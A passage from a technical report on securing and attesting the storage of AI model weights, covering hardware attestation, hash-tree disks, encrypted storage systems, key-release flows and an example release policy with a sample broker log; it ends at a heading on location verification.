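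Revocation matters because manufacturers find flaws in their own chips. Imamura describes the usual recovery, in which the manufacturer issues new firmware and revokes the old version, so that a report from a machine that has not updated fails the check. An operator who supplies the revocation list could keep sending an old one, so the verifier should fetch the list from the manufacturer or refuse lists past their expiry date.

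Reference values are harder to obtain. If the software is open source and its build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always produces the same bytes, the verifier can build it and compute the expected measurement. Tinfoil works this way and also publishes its measurements in a public log that it cannot rewrite. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), by the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the TPM, notes that such a log stops an operator from hiding a malicious version but does not guarantee that anyone inspected the software. If the software is closed, the verifier has to accept the vendor's value.

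A mismatch doesn't prove cheating either, because it may come from a faulty component or an update that nobody added to the list. The Trusted Computing Group warns that one bad signal can lead to hardware worth millions being wrongly condemned, and operators who see many false alarms will be tempted to loosen the checks.

#### Background check and passport

The party that acts on the attestation result, called the relying party, often leaves the checking to a separate verifier. Birkholz and colleagues describe two patterns. In the background-check pattern, the machine sends its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier and receives the result. In the passport pattern, the machine sends its evidence to the verifier and receives a signed result, which it can show to any number of relying parties.

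A background check suits a developer deciding whether to give a server the decryption key, because each request gets a current answer. A passport is better for an operator that reports to several regulators. One verifier could examine the four servers in the example claim each morning, and every regulator could read the same signed result. This would save the regulators work, and they would not need to see the operator's detailed measurements. But they would have to agree on a verifier they all trust, and by evening they would be relying on a result many hours old.

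### Adding the accelerators

The processor's report does not by itself cover the accelerators, which hold the decrypted weights most of the time. NVIDIA's recent data-centre chips have their own keys and sign their own reports. Birkholz and colleagues call a machine like this a composite device. Each part produces evidence about itself, and a lead attester (here, software in the virtual machine) collects it and passes it on.

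The verifier must also know that the reports come from the same machine. A shared nonce shows only that they are all fresh. An operator could forward the nonce to a genuine accelerator in another rack and run the model on an unprotected one. The encrypted connection between processor and accelerator can prevent this. It uses SPDM, the standard that also lets drives attest their firmware, and the Trusted Computing Group notes that the connection ends inside the confidential virtual machine, out of reach of the host's operating system. If the driver in the virtual machine checks each accelerator's identity when it sets up this connection, and sends weights only over connections set up this way, the weights can reach only accelerators that passed the check. The driver is part of the measured software, so a verifier can confirm that it behaves this way.

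Tinfoil checks the accelerators from inside the virtual machine. During start-up, measured software examines each accelerator's report and aborts if one fails. A customer who accepts the processor's report can then infer that the accelerators passed, but that check may have run weeks earlier, when the machine started. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026), a design for letting regulators observe AI systems under test, instead has the outside verifier check both Intel's report and NVIDIA's. For four servers with two accelerators each, the verifier must check twelve reports instead of four, but it can apply its own rules about accelerator firmware and use the latest revocation list.

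### Getting the weights into the report

A server's launch measurement is the same whichever version of the example model's weights it loads, because the server reads the weights from a drive after the virtual machine has started. Tinfoil (2026), in *How Tinfoil Proves Exactly What Model Is Running*, considered building the weights into the virtual machine's image but preferred to keep one image for many models. There are two common ways to add the weights afterwards.

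#### Measured software hashes the file

Imamura describes an open-source inference server that loads secret weights, computes their digest and binds it into the evidence. The digest can go into an RTMR, the IMA log or a report field that software can fill with its own data. On AMD and Intel processors, this field holds 64 bytes, enough for a 32-byte nonce and a 32-byte digest. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, Duddu and He (2026) hash the weights once at start-up and reuse the digest. Hardware reports are slow to produce, so their system creates a signing key inside the protected environment, attests the key once and uses it to sign later statements.

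If the server hashes the file on the drive and then reads it again to load it, the host, which controls the drive, could supply the approved file for the first read and a different one for the second. Duddu and He avoid this by hashing the copy already in protected memory. The example model is too large for a virtual machine with 128 GB of memory, but the server could read the file in pieces, hash each piece as it arrives, pass the same bytes to the accelerators and refuse to run the model if the final digest is wrong.

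IMA has a similar weakness. It hashes the whole file when the server opens it, but if memory runs short, the kernel drops parts of the file from memory and later rereads them from the drive without hashing them again.

#### The weights sit on a hash-tree disk

Tinfoil packs the weights into a read-only disk image and uses dm-verity, a Linux component that Android phones have used since 2013 to detect changes to their system software. dm-verity uses a hash tree, which lets the kernel check small parts of the image every time it reads them.

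dm-verity divides the example model's 140 GB into about 34 million blocks of 4 KiB (4,096 bytes) and computes a 32-byte hash of each. These hashes take up 1.09 GB. dm-verity then packs them into 4 KiB blocks, with 128 hashes in each, and hashes those blocks, repeating the process until a single block remains.

| Level | Number of 4 KiB blocks | Weights covered by one full block |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 34,179,688 | 4 KiB |
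| 1 | 267,029 | 512 KiB |
| 2 | 2,087 | 64 MiB |
| 3 | 17 | 8 GiB |
| 4 | 1 | the whole file |

The hash of the block at level 4 is the root hash, which is 32 bytes long and changes if any bit of the weights changes. The four levels of hashes together take up 1.10 GB, 0.8% as much as the weights, which is the same overhead that Tinfoil measured. A tree that combined hashes in pairs would need 26 levels.

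When the server reads a block of weights, the kernel hashes it and compares the result with the hash stored at level 1. It then checks the level 1 block against level 2, and so on up to the root. If any hash differs, the read fails and the server gets an error. The top three levels take up only 8.6 MB, so the kernel can easily keep them in memory once it has checked them. The kernel also catches changes the host makes to the disk after start-up, because it checks the weights again each time it reads them from the disk.

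In Tinfoil's tests on a fast NVMe drive, loading a model for the first time took about 80% longer with these checks. Once the weights are in the accelerators' memory, the checks no longer affect speed. Building the disk image and tree for a 183 GB model took about four minutes, and an operator does this only once per version.

The report must also cover the root hash. According to Tinfoil's documentation, the root hash is in a configuration file, and the hash of that file is on the kernel's command line (the settings the kernel receives at start-up), which the launch measurement covers. The report therefore fixes which weights the machine can load from that disk before the machine reads any of them.

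The root hash differs from the SHA-256 digest D in the example claim because it depends on the layout of the disk image and the settings of the tree. For a public model, anyone can download the files, run Tinfoil's open-source tool and compare root hashes. Outsiders cannot do this with private weights, so a measured program would have to read the weights once, compute both the root hash and D, and sign a statement that they belong to the same file. Without such a statement, users can still confirm that they get the same model each time, as Tinfoil notes.

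Developers can also sign their weight files. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes a signed list of a model's files that the developer stores alongside the model. A verifier could take reference digests from such a list. But checking the signature at download doesn't protect against the host altering the disk later, which is why Tinfoil did not consider signatures sufficient.

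#### Trust in the software that reports the digest

The processor signs the 64 bytes of software-supplied data without interpreting them. A program that has never opened the weight file could copy D from a website into this field and obtain a report with a valid signature. The digest is good evidence only if the launch measurement and the log identify software that hashes the weights it loads. A verifier who cannot examine that software learns only that some program supplied D.

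Hash trees depend on software in the same way. The Linux kernel documentation page *dm-ima* lists a dm-verity mode that ignores corruption, so a read continues even when a block doesn't match its hash. With this mode on, the report could contain the correct root hash while the server loaded different weights. Another option checks each block at most once, so the host could change a block after the first read. The verifier therefore needs to know these settings as well as the root hash.

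### Vouching for a file that nobody may see

A regulator can't tell what the file is from its digest, even if the digest is correct. An operator could pass every check described so far by loading an obsolete model of the right size onto the attested servers, presenting its digest as that of model M, and keeping the real model elsewhere.

Imamura traces the general problem to a 2004 paper by Sadeghi and Stüble, who argued that a program's digest identifies the program but does not guarantee how it will behave. They proposed property-based attestation, in which a machine proves that its software has a certain property. In later versions, either a trusted party inspected the software or the participants agreed on a published list of acceptable configurations. Neither method works well for something the owner wants to keep secret.

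Imamura replaces the trusted inspector with an auditing program that runs in a TEE and whose own code is public. For model weights, the procedure would be as follows:

1. The developer gives the auditing program the weights and the settings of a test, such as a benchmark for resistance to malicious prompts.
2. The program computes the weights' digest, runs the test and records the result.
3. It hashes the digest, the settings and the result together and puts this hash into an attestation report, which serves as a certificate.
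4. The verifier checks the report and confirms, from the public code, that the approved auditing program produced it.
5. The verifier compares the digest in the certificate with the one a deployed server reports. If they match, the test result applies to the weights on that server.

The certificate records a finished computation, so it contains no nonce, and the developer can reuse it for every server that loads the same file. If the manufacturer revokes the firmware the audit ran on, the developer must rerun the audit.

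A regulator could use this to test whether D belongs to model M. It could choose a set of questions, have the auditing program run the model in the file on them, and compare the score with the one the developer's public service gets. A large difference would expose a decoy, but a close match would be weaker evidence because two versions of a model can score almost the same.

The procedure also works for closed software, with an additional certificate that links the secret source code to the finished program. Imamura suggests checking whether confidential inputs can flow to untrusted outputs. The operator of a closed inference server could use such an audit to support the claim that the server never writes decrypted weights to a drive.

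So far this is mostly a design. Imamura's prototype ran a security scanner on a Python script in an older type of Intel TEE and did not test any weights. A developer could also run many audits and show only the favourable ones, so Imamura recommends that the relying party prescribe the tests. Even then, the test settings are public, so a developer could train a model to pass the tests. Tinfoil (2026) describes a related arrangement with Alejandro Tlaie Boria of Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, that can also keep the test private. The auditor supplies the evaluation, the laboratory supplies the weights, and only the results leave the protected environment.

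None of this improves the test itself. In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, Bicakci (2026) points out that attestation in a system for scoring grant proposals can show that the declared model processed an unaltered proposal, but not that the score was fair.

### Turning storage settings into evidence

Where readable copies of the weights might go depends on settings such as encryption, swap and the list of attached drives. Identifying the weights does not reveal those settings, and a setting becomes evidence only if measured software or hardware records it.

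Linux can record the configuration of some storage volumes in the IMA log. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the record for an encrypted volume includes the cipher and the key size, and the record for a hash-tree disk includes the root hash and the options described above. The kernel adds a record when someone loads, activates, renames or removes a volume, but only if the administrator has added a particular line to the IMA policy and restarted the machine. Without that line, the log doesn't show whether the server has encrypted volumes.

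The documentation's example record for an encrypted volume shows the AES cipher in XTS mode with a 32-byte key. XTS splits the key into two halves, so this is 128-bit encryption. Meeting RAND's 256-bit benchmark would require a 64-byte key. Records for encrypted volumes don't contain the key, so they can't show who else has a copy, and they don't name the underlying drive. Records for some other volumes give a device number such as 253:1, but the kernel assigns this number, and it has no fixed connection to the drive's serial number.

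By default, IMA also omits any record identical to an earlier one. If an administrator changes a volume from configuration A to configuration B and then back to A, the log may end with B. A verifier who needs the full history has to require a kernel built with the option that keeps duplicates.

Linux can record ten volume types in this way, but swap and ordinary partitions are not among them. The operator has to cover those differently, for instance with a measured image whose kernel does not support swap. The simplest approach is to fix as many settings as possible before launch and leave administrators no way to log in and change them. Tinfoil comes close to this design. Its disks are read-only, and temporary data is kept in memory and lost at shutdown. Customers can add a writable encrypted volume, but the measurement does not cover its contents, so a verifier who finds one should ask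 what the software may write to it.

Restrictions on writing often take effect only after launch. KNOX uses Landlock, a Linux feature that limits which files a process can read or write. Duddu and colleagues acknowledge that Intel's report does not directly show that these limits were in force. They suggest extending an RTMR with the rules, but leave this for future work. Network connections also need checking. Tinfoil's request router, which runs in its own confidential virtual machine, deliberately sends billing records to an outside server. Only the router's code prevents those messages from containing other data, so a verifier has to read that code.

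| Setting | How it can enter the report | What remains unknown otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption of the weight volume | Kernel record of the cipher and key size | Whether the server writes ciphertext to the drive |
| Hash-tree checks | Root hash and options in a measured configuration | Whether the server loaded the approved weights |
| Swap and crash dumps | Measured image that does not allow them | Whether readable weights reached a drive |
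| Mounted devices | Fixed list in a measured configuration, or a record of each mount | Whether the server could copy weights to another drive |
| Write paths | Rules added to a runtime register, or fixed in measured code | Which files and network addresses the server could write to |

### The gap between check and use

A report describes the machine at the moment of signing. If a verifier approves a server at 09:00 and relies on the result at 09:05, an administrator may have attached another drive in between. An attacker may also have used a bug to take over an approved program, which changes the program's behaviour but not the hash of its file.

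Repeating the exchange narrows this gap. Tinfoil's router checks each model server periodically and stops sending requests to one whose attestation has expired. Any change that the machine measures stays in the registers until the next restart, so hourly checks would catch it. But they could miss a restart into different software and then back into the approved software. An hour would leave ample time to copy 140 GB, which takes less than two minutes on a 10-gigabit connection. A TPM's signed report includes a count of restarts, which the verifier can use to detect the extra ones.

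The verifier also needs to know that it is communicating with the machine it has checked. Otherwise, an operator could answer the challenge from an approved server and handle everything else on another. Tinfoil has each virtual machine create a connection key whose private half never leaves its protected memory, and the report contains the public half. The customer's software refuses to send any data if the server presents a different key, so only the virtual machine that produced the report can complete the connection.

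Attestation gives no information about files outside the machine. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* covers only the protection of a model while it runs, and gives insecure backups as an example of what it leaves out.

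## Encrypting the weights and releasing keys only to attested machines

Once an operator has strongly encrypted the weights, the ciphertext can be stored anywhere, and security depends mainly on who can obtain the key. In the 34-copy deployment described at the start, the operator would have to account for the 30 servers that load the model, the system that generated the key and any backup of the key.

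Stray copies of the encrypted weights still carry some risk, because someone can keep one for years and wait for the key to leak. The key must therefore stay secret for as long as the weights are worth stealing. If it leaked, every stray copy could be decrypted, including those the operator never knew about.

### Encryption in the drive, the host or the virtual machine

A self-encrypting drive generates its own key, encrypts everything it writes to flash and decrypts everything it reads. The host unlocks the drive with a password after power-on. Until the drive locks again, it returns plaintext to any software allowed to send it read commands. The encryption protects the weights if somebody steals the drive or sends it away for repair, but it doesn't protect them from the host's administrator.

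Key Per I/O, a newer feature of some NVMe drives, lets the host load many keys into the drive's volatile memory, which is erased when the power goes off, and choose one for each read or write. Customers sharing a drive could therefore each have a separate key. But the drive still returns plaintext, and the software that loads the keys can usually read them, unless a key service has encrypted them so that only the drive can decrypt them.

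The host's operating system can also encrypt the data before it reaches the drive. The drive's firmware then handles only ciphertext, but the key is in the host's memory, which is acceptable for an operator that trusts its own administrators but of little use to a developer that rents the machine.

If software inside a confidential virtual machine encrypts the weights, the drive, host and hypervisor handle only ciphertext. TDISP lets a virtual machine accept a checked device into its protected area. *CVM-STORE* (Sommer, Misono and colleagues, 2026) points out that TDISP protects data on the way to and from the device, so software or the drive must still encrypt data at rest. The paper adds that TDISP hardware is not yet widely on sale.

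| Where encryption happens | Who can see the key | Who can read the weights as the server loads them | What the machine can attest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-encrypting drive | The drive's controller | The host and its administrator | The drive's firmware, if the drive supports this |
| Drive with Key Per I/O | The drive, and usually the software that loads the keys | The host and its administrator | The drive's firmware and the software that loads the keys |
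| Host | The host and its administrator | The host and its administrator | The host's start-up software, through its TPM |
| Confidential virtual machine | Software inside the virtual machine | Software inside the virtual machine | The launch measurement and the settings it covers |

If the key comes from outside the machine, whoever created it may also have a copy. An operator can use a self-encrypting drive beneath the encryption done in the virtual machine, but the operator's claim to an outsider then depends on the virtual machine.

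### Confidentiality, integrity and freshness

Confidentiality prevents the host from reading the weights, but not from damaging them. AES-XTS, a common disk cipher, does not detect changes. If the host alters one bit of ciphertext, the virtual machine decrypts the 16-byte block containing it to random values and reports no error. In the example model, each block holds eight parameters.

Integrity means that the virtual machine detects any changes the host makes to its data. Authenticated encryption provides this by storing a short tag with each piece of data. Computing a valid tag requires the key, so the host cannot forge one for altered data.

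Freshness means that the data is also the latest version. Tags don't provide this, because an old block with its old tag is still valid. Suppose version 1 of the example model has a flaw that lets users bypass its restrictions, and the developer replaces it with version 2 on the same volume, under the same key. The host copies the whole volume before the update. It later shuts down the virtual machine, restores the old copy and restarts the machine. The virtual machine passes attestation, receives the key, finds every tag correct and serves version 1. If the host restored only some of the blocks, the machine could load a mixture of the two versions. Sommer and colleagues give the example that an attacker might bring back a known backdoor.

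To prevent the host from restoring an old copy of the drive, something outside the drive must record which version is current. For weights that a server only reads, the root hash of a hash tree can do this if the launch measurement covers it, because an older version of the weights has a different root hash. But the host could also restore the old virtual machine image, which contains the old root hash. That image also has a valid launch measurement, so the key service will accept it unless someone has removed that measurement from the approved list. The operator therefore has to update the release policy whenever it retires a model, or use a new key for each version and stop releasing the old key.

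Neither method suits files that change every few minutes, such as training checkpoints. For those, an outside service can keep a counter that only goes up. The virtual machine raises the counter with each batch of updates and stores its value with the data. When the machine restarts, it rejects the data if the stored value is lower than the service's counter.

### The cost of protected storage

Encryption inside a confidential virtual machine is often considered slow, partly because all data from the drive must first pass through shared memory. Sommer and colleagues measured read speeds inside such a machine with the standard Linux tools and then with CVM-Store, a storage system they built at the Technical University of Munich. The last column of the table shows how long the 140 GB file would take to read at those speeds. LUKS is the usual Linux format for encrypted disks.

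| Method | Confidentiality | Integrity | Freshness | Read speed (GB/s) | Time to read 140 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | No | No | No | 6.56 | 21 s |
| LUKS with AES-XTS | Yes | No | No | 4.10 | 34 s |
| LUKS with AES-XTS and SHA-256 | Yes | Yes | No | 4.11 | 34 s |
| LUKS with AEGIS-128 | Yes | Yes | No | 5.07 | 28 s |
| dm-verity hash tree | No | Yes | If the report covers the root hash | 2.53 | 55 s |
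| CVM-Store, one thread | Yes | Yes | Yes | about 14 | 10 s |

The CVM-Store figure comes from a separate test on large files, so the comparison is only approximate, but the differences are still large. The unprotected drive reached 13.41 GB/s in an ordinary virtual machine, so the confidential machine lost half the speed before any encryption began.

#### CVM-Store

CVM-Store avoids most of this loss by taking over the drive from the Linux kernel. The host assigns a whole NVMe drive to the virtual machine, and a library inside the machine sends commands to it directly. The drive places ciphertext in shared memory, as before, and the library decrypts it straight into private memory, combining two steps that the kernel performs separately. The drive fetches the next piece while the library decrypts the current one.

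For files that a program writes once and then only reads, such as weights, CVM-Store computes a hash tree when the program writes the file. It keeps the root hash and a counter value in a protected index, and an outside service holds the latest counter value. If someone restores an older snapshot of the drive, its counter value is lower than the one the service holds, so CVM-Store does not open it.

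The threat model assumes that the host may read, change or replay anything outside the virtual machine, and that the drive may misbehave. It excludes physical attacks and side channels. Sommer and colleagues started from the standard driver library, which trusts the drive and keeps some of its own internal records in memory that the drive can reach. They moved those records into private memory and made the library check the drive's replies. The host can still see file sizes and when the machine reads the files, so it could recognise a 140 GB model without being able to read it.

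The test drive had a raw speed of 13.5 GiB/s for reading and 6.7 GiB/s for writing. On files of 256 MB or more, CVM-Store reached 96–99% of the raw read speed with a single thread. With one thread, an ordinary file system without encryption reached 30%, and Rollbaccine, an earlier system that protects against rollback, reached 19%. Both needed eight threads to match CVM-Store's single-thread speed.

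Sommer and colleagues then removed or replaced parts of the design to see how much each contributed. Waiting for each decryption to finish before fetching more data added 70–76% to the running time, and going back to the kernel's driver added 59–68%. Replacing the cipher, AEGIS-128X4, with the more common AES-256-GCM added 19–21%. AEGIS-128X4 has a 128-bit key, so an operator who switches to a standard cipher with a longer key to meet RAND's benchmark of 256-bit encryption should expect to lose some of the advertised speed.

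Ensuring freshness added 7–10% overhead when the system contacted the counter service after every operation, and as little as about 2.5% for files when it did so a few times a second. With the longer interval, a crash can lose more of the recent work. The tests simulated the service with a fixed 5-millisecond delay, so they are weak evidence of how a real one would perform under load. This overhead hardly matters for a finished model, because the counter has to change only when the operator installs a new version.

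Training benefits more. Encrypted saves of a 105 GB checkpoint from an 8-billion-parameter model ran at about 6.5 GB/s, the same speed as unencrypted saves. At that speed, one of the example model's 840 GB checkpoints would take a little over two minutes to save.

CVM-Store requires the inference server to call its library instead of opening ordinary files, and the virtual machine needs a modified Linux kernel. CVM-Store also doesn't support live migration, which is an advantage for a storage claim because the hypervisor can't secretly create a second copy of the volume on another server while the virtual machine runs.

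#### Hazel

CVM-Store's measurements cover only a local drive, but many data centres keep their drives in separate boxes that servers reach over a network. *Hazel* (Chrapek, Orenbach and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for these shared drives. Three of the paper's seven authors work for NVIDIA. In its threat model, the drives are untrusted, and the attacker may be a cluster administrator or another customer who can watch, alter or replay traffic.

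One difficulty with shared drives is that ciphers need an initialization vector (IV), a number used with the key in each encryption. Ordinary disk encryption uses the sector's position as the IV, so writing to the same sector twice reuses the IV. With AES-XTS, this reveals only whether the data has changed, but with AES-GCM, an authenticated cipher, it can expose the plaintext.

Even random IVs eventually repeat by chance. Chrapek and colleagues calculate that AES-GCM with a new random IV for every 16 bytes can safely write only 64.1 GB under one key, less than half of the example model. With one IV for each 4,096-byte sector, the same calculation allows about 16 TB, more than a hundred copies of the model. The limit would still be a problem for a store of several petabytes that many servers write to.

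Hazel uses counters as IVs instead. A key broker leases each server its own range of numbers, enough to write 1 TB, so two servers never use the same number and don't have to coordinate each write. The broker also supplies the keys. Another Hazel service, next to the drives, maintains the hash tree, so the servers don't have to fetch parts of the tree over the network or agree on every change.

With standard Linux tools, Chrapek and colleagues found that AES-XTS encryption could keep up with a single drive but used about 30% of the processor. Adding integrity protection raised processor use to 50–80% and cut throughput by up to half. Hazel moves this work to a BlueField-3, an NVIDIA network card with its own processors, and in the best cases slowed storage by 1–2%. The tests included AI training and synthetic loads.

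The drawback is that Hazel has more components to attest. Every Hazel service, including the one beside the drives, must run in a TEE and needs a little trusted memory that survives a power cut. The service on the customer's server checks the remote ones on the customer's behalf. This saves time at start-up, but the customer relies on that service to check them correctly.

Speed alone is not a strong reason to adopt CVM-Store or Hazel for serving a finished model. A server loads the example model once per start, which takes less than a minute even with the slowest method in the table. Ordinary disk encryption combined with an attested root hash would provide confidentiality, integrity and freshness. The two systems are more useful during training, when the cluster writes large files all day and can't compute their hashes in advance.

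### NVIDIA's release flow

Encrypted storage is only as good as the rule for handing out the key. NVIDIA's reference architecture provides such a rule for proprietary models on customers' machines. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes the process, which goes roughly as follows:

1. The model provider builds and signs a virtual machine image with the inference server inside. It encrypts the weights, writes a release policy and puts the key and the policy into a key management system.
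2. The platform operator prepares the firmware, the host and the accelerators and starts the virtual machine.
3. A verifier checks fresh attestations from the processor and the accelerators against the policy. It rejects disabled security features and accelerators in an unapproved state as well as unexpected firmware or software.
4. A key broker confirms who is asking and what the verifier decided, then sends the key into the virtual machine over a secure channel.
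5. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in protected memory and begins to accept requests.

The encrypted weights can be included in the image or come from separate storage, as NVIDIA's *Workload and Model Lifecycle* explains for the container version of the design. This choice doesn't affect the decision to release the key, but it does matter which programs can read the decrypted weights. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* requires every component that can read the decrypted weights, users' prompts or the model's intermediate results to be inside the attested boundary.

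The software that requests a disk's decryption key cannot be stored on the locked disk, so a virtual machine must first start some software from elsewhere, in a form that the processor can measure. NVIDIA's *IP Protection Security Architecture with FLARE and Confidential Computing* describes this arrangement in software that lets several organisations train a model jointly. The critical disk partitions stay locked until a remote service has checked both the base system and the application. The virtual machine has no shell and opens only approved network ports.

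The policy can block ordinary shortcuts as well as attacks. The sample image in NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* disables remote login and the root shell, and its digest must be on the reference list before the broker may release a production key. If an engineer adds a shell to investigate a fault, the digest changes and the machine gets no key. NVIDIA allows an emergency access path if the parties approve it separately, but a model provider should treat any such path as a way the weights could leak.

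NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* reports a validation on Dell servers with AMD processors and Blackwell accelerators, using products from the security company Fortanix to check the attestation evidence and release the key. The validation suggests that the parts work together, but it does not test their resistance to attack. Elsewhere NVIDIA writes that the broker waits until "the hardware mathematically proves the enclave is secure". That claim is too strong, because a signed report does not show that the measured software keeps the weights secret.

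#### Sealing the key to one launch

The secure channel must end in the virtual machine that produced the evidence, or the host could have the key sent somewhere else.

CVM-Store prevents this in much the same way that Tinfoil protects its customers' connections. The virtual machine generates a new key pair each time it starts and includes the hash of the public key in its attestation report. The disk key's owner checks the report, then encrypts the disk key with that public key. Anyone, including the host, can deliver the encrypted key, because only that launch of the virtual machine can decrypt it. In tests by Sommer and colleagues, the whole exchange took 188 milliseconds on the virtual machine's side.

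The machine loses its private key when it restarts. It then has to pass attestation again, even if nothing has changed, so the owner can refuse to release the key to the weights at every restart.

In its outline of the steps, NVIDIA mentions a secure channel but does not state how the channel is tied to the attestation report. A provider that adopts the design should ask for that detail.

#### Control of the key service

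NVIDIA's flow places the key management system on-premises, which in this architecture normally means at the customer's site. This lets the model restart when the outside connection is down, but it also puts the key close to the people the provider wants to protect it from. If the customer's administrators can read the key directly or edit the policy, they don't need to defeat the attestation.

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* assigns the policy to the model provider and its enforcement to a "key-management authority", a term that does not identify who that is. For containers, NVIDIA lets the operator choose whether to use an external key management system. A provider could keep the key in a hardware security module (a tamper-resistant device for keys) that only its own staff can configure, or run the broker at its own site. The second option is easier to defend to a regulator, but every restart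 then requires a working connection to the provider.

### The Anthropic and Pattern Labs paper

Anthropic's 2025 paper with Pattern Labs, a security company, addresses a somewhat different situation, in which the developer runs its own model on a cloud provider's machines, so its customers never host the weights. The paper distinguishes three parties to an inference computation, including the model owner, which is usually the organisation that trained the model.

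Anthropic says the work is meant to protect its weights against increasingly capable attackers and to prove to users that their data stays private. The same mechanism can serve both aims, because a machine that can prove what software it runs can receive a model key from the developer and a private prompt from a user. But users need evidence that Anthropic does not control. For its own weights, Anthropic can write the policy, hold the key and check the reports itself. That is enough to guard against its cloud provider, but it gives outsiders no evidence unless Anthropic shares the records.

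NVIDIA offers specific products and a sequence of steps, while the Anthropic paper is a design study. Anthropic describes the approach as one part of a larger effort to secure its models. Neither document is evidence that a particular company's weights are protected this way today.

### OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest

A provider with many customers would have to repeat these arrangements for each type of machine and each key service. In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company, released an open standard called the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), which lets a developer state the conditions under which its weights may be decrypted. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* reports that the release includes a developer-preview specification, a Python software kit and a public test suite.

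The exchange resembles CVM-Store's. The protected program requests a single-use challenge from a key broker. Evidence from the processor, and from the accelerators if the developer requires it, binds together the challenge, the program's measurement and a transport key for this launch. The broker checks the evidence and seals the decryption key to the attested program only if everything matches.

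OPAQUE's Imran Siddique says that existing products protect the customer from the model, and that "WCM protects the model from the customer". But NVIDIA's reference architecture is already designed to protect the model from the customer. If other companies adopt WCM, it could add a common format, so that a developer can write its conditions once and an auditor can read them without learning each vendor's policy language.

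The test suite contains 91 cases across four levels, with 32 at the lowest, then 37, 12 and 10. All of them use artificial evidence and root certificates, and they skip the cryptographic checks for accelerators. A pass shows that an implementation follows the protocol's logic, for instance by refusing a key when it should, but a developer could pass every case on a laptop with no confidential hardware. The quick-start example runs the broker and the protected program in one ordinary Python process with a placeholder key.

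OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate AMD and Intel confidential servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. It also reports that two independent builds of the software kit produced identical output across 5,948 files, which helps users compare the published code with what they installed. Help Net Security advises developers to test on the machines they plan to use, and notes that no one can tell from a valid signature whether an attacker has extracted the signing key from the chip.

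### Withdrawing access after release

WCM lets a developer withdraw access if conditions change, and NVIDIA's broker could do the same by refusing the next key request. The effect of withdrawing access depends on what the machine did with the key while it had it.

A machine that is already running the model has the weights in its accelerators' memory and doesn't need to request the key again. If the developer withdraws the key, the machine may keep running the model until its next restart, which could be months away. A lease shortens this period by requiring the approved software to renew its permission, for example every 24 hours, or else erase the key and the weights from memory and stop. The lease works only if the software enforces it, so the launch measurement has to cover the code that does this. The software also needs a clock that the host can't slow down or set back.

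| What remains outside the developer's control | Effect of withdrawing the key |
|---|---|
| Ciphertext only | Nobody can load the model from it |
| A running model without a lease | The model runs until the machine restarts |
| A running model with a lease | The model stops when the lease ends, if the software works as intended |
| A copy of the key | None for ciphertext under that key |
| A copy of the readable weights | None |

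Changing the key doesn't help in the last two cases, because someone with the old key and the old ciphertext still has the same model. A new key does protect the next version. Separate keys for each site limit the damage from a leak, because a key from one site won't open ciphertext copied from another. The developer would have to encrypt the weights separately for each site, but encrypting 140 GB takes less than half a minute at the speeds Sommer and colleagues measured.

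Withdrawing the key is a good way to end a contract with a customer whose machines have worked properly, but a weak response to a suspected theft. If a developer learns that an approved image had a flaw that could have exposed plaintext, withdrawing the key prevents further use of that image but doesn't show whether someone had already exploited the flaw.

### A release policy for the example model

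The following policy is an invented example for the 140 GB model with digest D, the four servers in building B and the list L of approved measurements. It assumes two accelerators per server.

| Subject | Condition for releasing the key |
|---|---|
| Key | The request is for key W-2, which opens only the current version of the weights. |
| Server | The processor's signing key belongs to one of the four listed servers. |
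| Software | The launch measurement is on list L, and both debug mode and migration are off. |
| Firmware | The processor and the accelerators run listed versions, and the revocation lists are less than 24 hours old. |
| Accelerators | There are exactly two, both in confidential mode and connected through the measured driver. |
| Time | The broker issued the nonce within the last 60 seconds and has not seen it in an earlier request. |
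| Delivery | The broker seals W-2 to the public key named in the processor's report. |
| Lease | Permission lasts 24 hours. The software then renews it or erases the key and the weights. |
| Record | The broker writes the log entry before it sends the key. |
| Changes | The developer and an outside party both sign each new policy, and the broker rejects lower version numbers. |

The last condition matters as much as the technical ones because without it, an administrator could add a fifth server to the list for ten minutes, release the key to it, and then restore the old policy. The rule about version numbers prevents anyone from reinstating a policy that still accepts a retired image.

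Because of the lease, all four servers stop if the broker is out of service for a day. An operator would probably run two brokers, and the log would then have to cover both.

A successful request from the second server might leave this entry, with letters in place of the long hashes:

```
time              2026-10-01 09:00:04 UTC
decision          released
policy            version 12, digest P
key               W-2 (name only)
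weights           digest D
server            2 of 4, processor key H2
measurement       entry 3 on list L
accelerators      G3, G4
nonce             N
sealed to         public key with digest T
evidence          digest E, full copy in archive
revocation lists  2026-10-01
lease ends        2026-10-02 09:00:04 UTC
previous entry    digest Q
signature         key broker
```

An auditor can fetch the archived evidence, confirm that its digest is E and repeat the broker's checks. Each log entry includes the digest of the previous one, so an operator who removes an entry has to rewrite every entry after it. An outsider who regularly receives a copy of the newest entry can detect this. On a normal day the log should contain four releases, plus one for each restart. It should also record refusals, because a request from an unknown server may be the earliest sign that someone is trying to use the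 ciphertext elsewhere.

The broker never sees the weights, so it copies digest D from the policy. The digest line is therefore evidence about the loaded model only if the software on list L refuses to run a file with any other digest. The "released" line records only what this broker did. A person who kept a copy of key W-2 when generating it could decrypt the file without creating a log entry, so the broker's log is incomplete without a record of how the key was made and who was present.

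The server's entry identifies a processor by its signing key, so the entry would look the same if the server had left building B.

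## Showing which building or country a machine is in

Attestation identifies a processor and its software but not their location, because the processor has no sensor to measure it. Adding a satellite receiver would help little. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that GPS signals often can't get through the walls of a data centre and that an attacker can fake them. A verifier therefore has to learn the location from somebody who has seen the machine, or from a signal whose speed has a physical limit.

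### A location tag written at installation

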